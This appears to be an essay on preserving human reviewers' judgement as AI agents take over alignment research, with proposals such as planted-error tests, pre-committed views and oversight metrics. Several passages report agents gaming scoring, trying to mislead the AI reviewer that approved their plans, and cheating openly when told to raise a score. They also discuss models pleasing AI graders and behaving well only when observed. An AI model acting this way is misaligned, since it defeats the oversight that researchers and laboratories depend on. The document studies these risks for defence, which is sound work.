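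Another objection on LessWrong was that the researchers could discuss their views and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged conversation, but accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. This concession matters because the researchers showed no clear agreement before they talked.

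In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Baig and colleagues did not test, and found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

Results from another benchmark, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), suggest the opposite. Sherburn gave models eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt.

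The TasteVal and TASTE benchmarks use "taste" for different abilities. In TasteVal, the model sees the outcome of each experiment before it designs the next, so it can recover from a bad guess, and a final score shows whether it succeeded. A judge in TASTE gets no feedback, and the only standard is what other people think. Someone reviewing an unfamiliar measure of honesty is usually in the same position as the TASTE judge.

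Other tests of research judgement also use human opinion as the standard. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. An idea better than anything people published would also have counted as a miss. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores, so a model would lose marks for spotting a flaw the reviewers had missed.

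### When a benchmark supplies the answer

When researchers can try two ideas and measure the results, they don't have to argue about which looks better. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude agents reduced ten known failures in small open models, and a program scored every attempt. The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, ranging from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

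The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers had only one attempt.

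In a second test, which bears more closely on human judgement, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well, so the researcher's advice on where to begin had no measurable benefit. However, all the agents had read the published literature, which contains many human ideas.

People still made many of the judgements these results depend on. They chose the ten failures and the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, they read roughly 25 of its test items and 25 model responses. If they accepted a bad benchmark, the agents would spend two days improving the wrong thing.

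People also decided how much harm to the model's other abilities was acceptable in a successful method, which is a judgment about what matters in a model. The rule rejected a method only if the decline was too large to attribute to chance, so with tests of this size a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. The ability to follow instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

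The wording of the claim also needed judgement. The first version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the methods in its introduction as "preserving general capability" and contrasted "an objective benchmark" with "a fallible human". The current version says "largely preserving", omits the contrasting phrase, and replaces "Reliably" in the title with "Well-characterized". A good reviewer asks for corrections like these, and a benchmark score could not have produced them.

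AI systems did much of the remaining checking. The agents and the monitors that checked their code for cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. In further tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and graded the responses. The monitors confirmed 39 cheating attempts. In 26 of them, agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, and in eight, they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved the plans. Nobody knows how many attempts the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

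Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought its alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This suggests that agents may soon do much of the routine work of alignment training. But the score covers only the ten failures, so a model could score well and still have a problem that nobody had thought to measure. Whether it has such a problem is the kind of fuzzy question that most worries Bowkis and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such questions.

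### Assessors who knew what to expect

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which describes a test where people assessed complete pieces of AI research done by agents. The agents worked on the central questions from two unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers. They had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and no human help with the engineering. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work. They gave it 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

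The agents completed the engineering but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs, had trouble abandoning unpromising approaches, and lost sight of their instructions. They also kept poor track of their resources and responded without much imagination when a study's design turned out to be flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra repeated nearly all of these mistakes in a further run.

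The assessors in this case were about as well prepared as reviewers can be, because they had worked on the same questions themselves. The agents produced a working program and a finished article, but the assessors were not convinced that the agents had answered the question. The assessors may have been hard on rivals to their own papers, and two papers are a very small sample.

A reader who knows what people have already achieved can also judge the size of a result. Suppose an agent reports that its new training method raises a model's score by 3 points. That gain is small if a method invented by people raises the score by 20, but a reader who doesn't know about the earlier method may be impressed. In alignment research, the agents may be working on something no person has tried, in which case there is no human result to compare with.

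*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* covers three automated alignment projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, described in dense jargon. Researchers who read through the logs often came away with biased or incorrect impressions, even though they were still in practice at alignment research. The agents sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would. They also often misunderstood the spirit of a task when a metric was used as a proxy for it. These case studies include no measured error rate, but they are among the few accounts of people trying to follow automated alignment research itself.

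Prior knowledge can also make an error easy to find. A chart in the post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggested that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a certain paper. A reader pointed out that Anthropic released the model in October 2025, two months before the paper appeared. Anyone could have checked the dates, but the reader also found it suspicious that Haiku, a small model, had supposedly memorised something that the much larger Fable had not. That suspicion took some familiarity with how models behave, and it would have been a reason to doubt the chart even if the paper had been old enough for Haiku to have trained on it.

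### Whether AI judges could replace human ones

If AI models become better reviewers than people, the loss of human skill may not matter. The case that they will is strongest for research with a measurable outcome. On Sherburn's problems, the efficiency of leading models relative to experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months. AI work can also be much cheaper, as Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a researcher.

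The evidence is much weaker for judgements without such an outcome. The best model in TASTE did worse than researchers on cases that researchers found clear, though Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Recognising a model that judges better than researchers would be a harder problem.

A test like TASTE can't show that a model is better than today's experts at judging proposals. If researchers are right 87 percent of the time, as in the earlier calculation, a model that always chose the better proposal would match their answers only 87 percent of the time, because it would lose marks whenever they were wrong. A model that had learned to imitate the researchers, including their shared mistakes, could score higher. A high score would still be good evidence that a model can stand in for those experts.

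Disagreements would be more informative. A laboratory could record the cases in which an AI judge and its experts reach different verdicts, then find out who was right. For example, if they disagree about whether a result will hold on a larger model, the laboratory can run the experiment on that model. If the AI judge were right in 60 of 100 such disputes, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a coin would do that well only about one time in 35. After a year of such results, the laboratory would have decent grounds for trusting the judge on that kind of question.

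The record would need to include work by agents that have learned to please AI judges. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will value, whether or not the user wants it. A judge may be accurate on papers written by people and still be easy for such an agent to fool. A judge and an agent from the same family of models may also share blind spots. In the test on statistical genetics projects, each model usually preferred its own solution to the other's, a bias that is a flaw in a referee.

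Some disputes can't be settled this way in time. For example, an honesty test may miss a model that behaves well only when observed, and the laboratory may not find out until somebody deploys the model. For such questions, a laboratory has to infer the judge's reliability from its record on easier questions, and someone has to decide whether the easier questions are similar enough. Baig and colleagues think that measuring models on safety research will probably continue to require human data. If the people who supply those data are out of practice, their mistakes become part of the standard the laboratory uses to choose its AI judge. Human skill therefore matters at least until there is another way to show that AI judges are reliable, and it matters most for the questions where that is hardest to show.

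### What a baseline would need

None of these studies followed the same safety researchers over the months or years in which they delegated more of their work. TASTE measured ten people once. MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers, had about 394 applicants for its summer 2026 programme evaluate a hypothetical research direction, according to its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. It scored them and labelled those who misused AI tools "Cheated". If MATS tested the same people again in two years, with fresh material of equal difficulty, it could compare those who had mostly run their own experiments with those who had mostly supervised agents. People choose such jobs for their own reasons, so the comparison would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but MATS would have the earlier scores that Casner and colleagues lacked.

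Agreement between reviewers would be a poor measure to track over those two years. If they all began asking the same AI model for its opinion before giving their own, they would agree more often, and a laboratory could mistake this for an improvement. A useful baseline needs questions with known answers, such as whether a paper contains a particular planted error, and reviewers who answer them without help.

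## Proposals for keeping reviewers competent

Regular tests would show a laboratory that its reviewers are getting worse, but they wouldn't stop the decline. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the overseer, give the fullest list of measures that might stop it. Five of their suggestions suit a team that runs alignment experiments. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's, regularly do some of the work without AI, rotate between tasks, check work that contains deliberately planted errors, and have nothing to gain by approving a result.

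Mitchell and colleagues collected these ideas from earlier research and did not test them. They had few tests to draw on. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or studies people doing artificial checking tasks.

### Recording a view before reading the agent's

The researcher with the deception experiment could do this twice. Before the agent starts, she writes down how large an effect she expects and which controls the experiment needs. When the agent finishes, she reads the code and the raw conversations and notes what she thinks they show before reading the write-up. She is much more likely to notice a missing control if she has her own list to check against.

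This might take half an hour per experiment. Someone who receives twenty reports a day couldn't do it for every one, so a team would probably have to reserve it for the results that matter most, such as those other people will build on.

Researchers have tested this measure more than most of the others, with mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) sums up earlier experiments in which people had to commit to a judgement, or wait, before they saw an AI system's recommendation. This reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than giving people explanations did. But three similar measures failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

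Reviewers who commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's when they saw it, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but it is a bad habit in someone whose job is to find out whether the AI is right.

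Research decisions may be just as easy to sway. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests.

What the researcher writes down probably matters too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several ways of making people think harder about an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. Drawing attention to the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, but users found a what-if exercise more helpful. A laboratory that let its staff vote on the method might therefore pick a less effective one. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev,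 Franklin and Osindero suggest that experts give detailed reasons for each judgement or write a pre-mortem, a list of ways the result could turn out to be wrong.

These experiments measured how much people relied on AI at the time, so they don't show whether people who commit first are still better reviewers a year later. They may be, because a researcher who keeps her written predictions can check them later and see which kinds of result she misjudges.

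### Regular work without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Tomašev and colleagues consider how a system should divide tasks between people and machines, and suggest that it should "perhaps occasionally" give a person a task that an AI would otherwise have done, purely to maintain the person's skill. Otherwise, they warn, people may still be able to delegate work without being able to judge the outcome.

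Each researcher on an alignment team could spend one day a fortnight redoing a small experiment that an agent has already finished. She would start from the research question, without seeing the agent's code, and compare her version with the agent's at the end. The comparison would give her feedback and occasionally expose a mistake in the agent's work. She should practise the parts that build judgement, such as constructing the test set, reading transcripts and tracing a strange number to its cause.

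If a team of ten worked without AI one day in ten, it would give up the equivalent of one full-time researcher. It would also have to check that people did not use AI on those days. Pilots' recurrent checks are the nearest equivalent in an established profession, and it is unclear how well they preserve the ability to diagnose an unexpected fault. Regular unaided work is so far only a proposal for preserving research judgement.

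Rotation groups the same practice into longer blocks. A researcher might supervise agents for six weeks and then run experiments by hand for two. Longer blocks suit work that needs concentration, but at each change a project passes to someone who doesn't know its history. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people who monitored an automated system became better at detecting its failures after they had done the task by hand for a while. This is good evidence that a spell of manual work restores attention, but it provides little evidence about skills that fade over years.

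A common objection is that people will adapt. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that writing, arithmetic and computers often led people to reorganise their mental work rather than lose ability. They think the danger comes from delegating without any structure. On this view, researchers don't need to run experiments by hand, just as accountants don't need to do long division.

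Mitchell and colleagues reply that a person using a search engine evaluates the documents it returns, whereas a person using an agent has to authorise actions across a long plan. They add that AI is changing faster than people can adjust. Overseeing an agent is hard for these reasons, but people can learn to do hard jobs.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers a better reason for doubt. In the study, 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks participants could run. People who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57 percent of these defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and beginners 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

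The percentages are rough because the experiment included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. But if supervising agents were enough to teach people to catch the agents' mistakes, we would expect the opposite pattern. The result supports keeping up knowledge of the subject, though the experiment can't show that practising by hand is the best way to do it.

### Whether a laboratory can afford the practice

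Competition is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, including one week of human review. Halving the review saves half a week, or 5 percent. If agents then cut the other nine weeks to almost nothing, halving the review nearly doubles the team's speed. Pistillo and colleagues use this logic, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that each step towards full automation increases the speed a team gives up by keeping the remaining human steps. AI companies also expect that an early lead could become permanent, which adds to the pressure to cut review.

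The argument applies more to review than to practice. Review delays a project because nobody can build on the result until the review is done. Repeating a finished experiment for practice takes a researcher's time but doesn't hold up the next result. A laboratory could set aside a tenth of its reviewers' time for practice, especially when agents do most of the work.

A company may still not want to set aside hours for unaided practice if a rival spends those hours on getting ahead. For markets in which AI agents compete on price and speed, Tomašev and colleagues propose "safety floors", mandatory checks that nobody may skip to save money. Their examples are financial transactions and health data, and they don't extend the idea to laboratories. A similar rule for AI companies could require a minimum amount of unaided practice or a minimum standard of review, so that careful companies would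 not fall behind careless ones.

### Planting errors

A colleague can test a reviewer by planting an error in a sound piece of research. He might move forty test conversations into the training data, change the grader so that refusals count as honest answers, or delete the sentence reporting that a control failed. The reviewer receives the altered report among her ordinary work. After she gives her verdict, she learns what he changed, and the team restores the original before anyone builds on it. If the team loses track of a planted error, the error stays in its research.

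Mitchell and colleagues call errors planted to test reviewers "canaries", and suggest that a reviewer who misses them could take a break, switch tasks or retrain. They also warn that a company could use the results to judge employees' performance. People would then have a reason to look for the planted errors instead of reviewing the research.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results are another reason not to rely on reviewers' own estimates instead. In 79 percent of the cases where participants failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

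Planted errors are a well-tested way to measure reviewers, but nobody has shown that they keep reviewers competent. In one study, researchers added nine major errors to each of three reports of medical trials and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each report, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors. AI had not affected these reviewers' skills, so a laboratory whose staff find a third of planted errors can't conclude from that alone that they have lost skill. It needs to see whether the figure changes.

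A large share of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by removing information from a paper. The missing control in the deception experiment is also an omission.

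Litvak's result is also the best evidence for another objection, that better tools will make human skill less important. If a group of AI reviewers catches 93 percent of errors, a laboratory should use one. But Litvak did not count false alarms, and a system that objected to every sentence would have caught all 100 planted errors. It is also unclear whether real errors resemble the planted ones.

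Tools that only help people inspect work have done less well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but argue that they are not enough, partly because tired or unskilled reviewers will not use them well. It would be sensible to let AI systems look for the errors they are good at finding and to test people mainly on what the systems miss.

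### How many planted errors a team needs

Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors in January and 11 of 20 in July. Her catch rate has fallen from 80 to 55 percent, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.18. If her skill had not changed, a gap at least this large would still appear about 18 percent of the time. The results are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a loss of about 50 percentage points.

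To plan a better test, a laboratory has to decide how large a decline it wants to be able to detect. Let p₁ be the original catch rate and p₂ the later one. With the usual 5 percent threshold for significance (two-sided) and an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline if it is real, the number of planted errors needed in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

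For a fall from 80 to 60 percent, this is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80.

| Catch rate falls from 80% to | Planted errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 290 |
| 60% | about 80 |
| 50% | about 40 |
| 40% | about 20 |

With 20 errors in each period, a laboratory could reliably detect only a drop to about 40 percent. If the true rate fell to 60 percent, it would notice at most about a quarter of the time.

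No reviewer has time for 80 planted errors on top of her job, so teams have to pool their results, for example from eight reviewers with ten errors each. The pooled results can show that the team has declined but not which reviewers are responsible, which has the advantage of making them less useful for judging individual employees.

The formula assumes that each catch or miss is independent of the others, which won't quite be true. If all eight reviewers see the same ten errors, the result may depend heavily on those ten. Reviewers may also decline at different rates. A careful team would therefore give each reviewer different errors and use more than 80 in total.

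The test also needs some reports with no planted errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. If a test contains 80 faulty reports and 80 sound ones, and each takes an hour to review, eight reviewers dividing them equally will spend 20 hours each. Hiding the errors in real work saves most of that time, since somebody had to review those reports anyway. But the team then has less control over how hard the test is, and doesn't know which of the other reports are sound.

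Between tests, a laboratory could monitor signs that are easier to measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of that gap is the time it takes to fix a defect, so a short review is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that the reviewer missed something.

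### Keeping the difficulty equal

A change in the difficulty of the test errors can easily look like a change in the reviewers' skill. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 75 percent of the silent defects in a task about billing and 8 percent in a task about conflicts. Suppose three quarters of the errors in a laboratory's first test were as easy as the billing defects and the rest were as hard as the conflict defects, and its second test reversed those proportions. The expected catch rate would drop from 58 to 25 percent even if the reviewers' skill had not changed.

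The usual solution is to write all the errors at the start, sort them by type and split each type at random into two sets. Half the reviewers get set A in January and set B in July, and the other half get them in the opposite order. If set B is harder, it lowers the January score of one group and the July score of the other by about the same amount. Dissanayake and colleagues balanced their two sets of tasks this way.

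Taking a test can also make people better at it. Between the two halves of the programming experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half and 51 percent in the second. They may have learned from the feedback or got used to the setup, and it is hard to tell which without a group that received no feedback. In a laboratory, an improvement like this could hide a decline in reviewers' skill. The team should give reviewers a practice round before the first test that counts.

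Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that the alertness people feel after catching a mistake may wear off quickly. A test with an error in every report would measure reviewers at their most alert and overstate how many errors they catch on an ordinary day.

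Even two perfectly balanced sets will become dated. Agents may stop making an error that was typical six months earlier, and reviewers would then be right to stop looking for it. A laboratory could keep part of the test fixed to compare scores over time, and update the rest with mistakes that current agents have made.

### Who should approve the work

A reviewer may see a problem and still have reasons to let it pass. Mitchell and colleagues propose that nobody should oversee an AI system's work if they benefit when that work is approved. For the deception experiment, the reviewer would come from another team, report to a different manager, and earn no credit when the method goes into use. Her targets should not include the number of reports she clears.

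A reviewer from outside the project has less context and needs longer to understand the work, and Collins's second test suggested that good researchers can be weak judges of a neighbouring field. The separation is also incomplete, because everyone at a company benefits when its next model comes out on time. Mitchell and colleagues base the proposal on earlier work about what makes oversight effective, and cite no experiment in which separating the roles made AI reviewers catch more errors.

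A research director who wants to delegate more work to AI has a reason to make the planted errors in reviewers' tests easy to find, so someone else should write the tests, preferably someone outside the company.

### Tying delegation to the catch rate

A company could use the share of planted errors its reviewers catch to decide how much to delegate to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies keep a list of the actions AI systems may take with different levels of human approval. A company could agree to extend that list only while its reviewers catch enough planted errors. For example, it might let agents choose their own measures of honesty only if reviewers catch at least 70 percent of the errors.

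The rule would have to allow for chance. A team that finds 16 of 20 errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent, so it can't show that it meets the standard. A team that finds 64 of 80 has the same score, but its likely range is about 70 to 87 percent, which just passes. A company that tests its reviewers on too few errors would therefore have to delegate less work to AI.

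The company would also have to decide whose catch rate to measure. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the people behind them. If the monitors catch 90 percent of flaws and people catch half of the rest, 5 percent get through. If the monitors improve to 95 percent while people catch only 20 percent of the rest, 4 percent get through. The combined figure has improved, but the company now depends almost entirely on the monitors. Others could see this if the company also reported the people's catch rate separately.

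No AI laboratory is known to base how much work it delegates on the share of errors its reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' monitors, found that no comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors had been run or made public. Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. These reviewers check agents' behaviour for signs of danger rather than judge research, but the two jobs require some of the same skills. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which.

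Other industries already run such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays to measure how many they notice. US clinical laboratories must analyse test samples alongside patients' samples, without being told the known results, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues caution that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so real catch rates are probably lower than measured.

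If reviewers' scores fall below the standard, the laboratory should take some work back from the agents, but by then it may have too few people who can do that work. It could instead add a second reviewer or slow down for a few months while people practise. A rule requiring a response to low scores is therefore most useful early, while the laboratory still has these options.

Some people think reviewers' competence won't matter for long, because well-aligned AI won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated. They add that developers often train AI systems on human approval, so weaker reviewers could make the systems worse.

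People also have to establish that an AI system is aligned before they can stop checking it, which requires reviewers who can tell whether the evidence is strong. Afterwards, people may reasonably let some of their skills lapse.

### Whom to train

Practice and testing are expensive enough that a laboratory or funder has to choose who receives them. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues for giving priority to senior people. He divides alignment research into four kinds of work: running experiments that someone has already specified, doing open-ended technical work, turning vague concerns into precise questions, and deciding which directions are worth pursuing. In March 2026, he expected AI to take over nearly all of the first kind within 6 to 12 months. He did not expect it to replace human judgement about questions and directions within 18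 months.

Africa concludes that funders should stop paying people to implement experiments and instead invest heavily in researchers with good taste and in tools that let them do more. As experiments become cheaper to carry out, choosing the right ones becomes more valuable. He has low confidence in his advice to hire many such researchers.

This is good advice if the important decisions will all come within a couple of years, because a beginner who starts today won't be ready in time. Over a longer period, it would use up the supply of senior researchers, since Africa doesn't explain where the next generation will get their judgement. Today's senior researchers learned much of their judgement by implementing experiments. A funder could pay newcomers to do some of this work as training, even if an agent does it more cheaply.

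Funders would also need to recognise good taste. The ten safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed about ordinary pairs of proposals no more often than expected by chance, so asking a few respected people to name the best judges may not work well. A reviewer's record of making predictions or catching planted errors would be better evidence than reputation.

Tomašev and colleagues warn against relying on watching agents work as a way to train beginners. They propose a system that tracks what each junior researcher can do and gives her tasks slightly beyond that. An agent would do part of each task with her or supply a template, then help less as she improved. Nobody has tested such a system on researchers. The guided tutor in the Turkish school, which worked on a similar principle, did no harm but did not raise exam scores.

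A short course in reviewing would be the cheapest option, but the evidence that it works is weak. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers for medical journals, who received workshops, self-study material, mentoring or an editor's rating of their reviews. On average their reviews did not improve, although the trials varied so much that a modest benefit is still possible. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that it may be too late to teach researchers how to review by the time they start reviewing.

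*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests that longer and more structured training programmes may work better, and that reviewers could be tested on manuscripts prepared for the purpose. Such tests would show reviewers exactly what they had missed, which an editor's rating doesn't. The paper also notes that reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology tend to write better reviews. If the same is true in alignment, a year of designing experiments may help a future reviewer more than a week of reviewer training.

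Until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons designers predicted how a device would perform and checked their predictions in tests. The weapons laboratories then had to train people without this practice. They relied on experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion and on computer simulations, which they compared with records of old tests. At Los Alamos, experienced designers also taught newcomers in a formal programme.

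An alignment laboratory could use its own records in the same way. It could keep a library of finished experiments, including failures, and have newcomers predict each result before seeing it. They would get through far more experiments in a month than they could run themselves, and each would have a known result. But this would test only how well they judge old systems. The weapons in the US stockpile have changed slowly since 1992, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. The library would therefore need a steady supply of new experiments that people understood well enough to explain.
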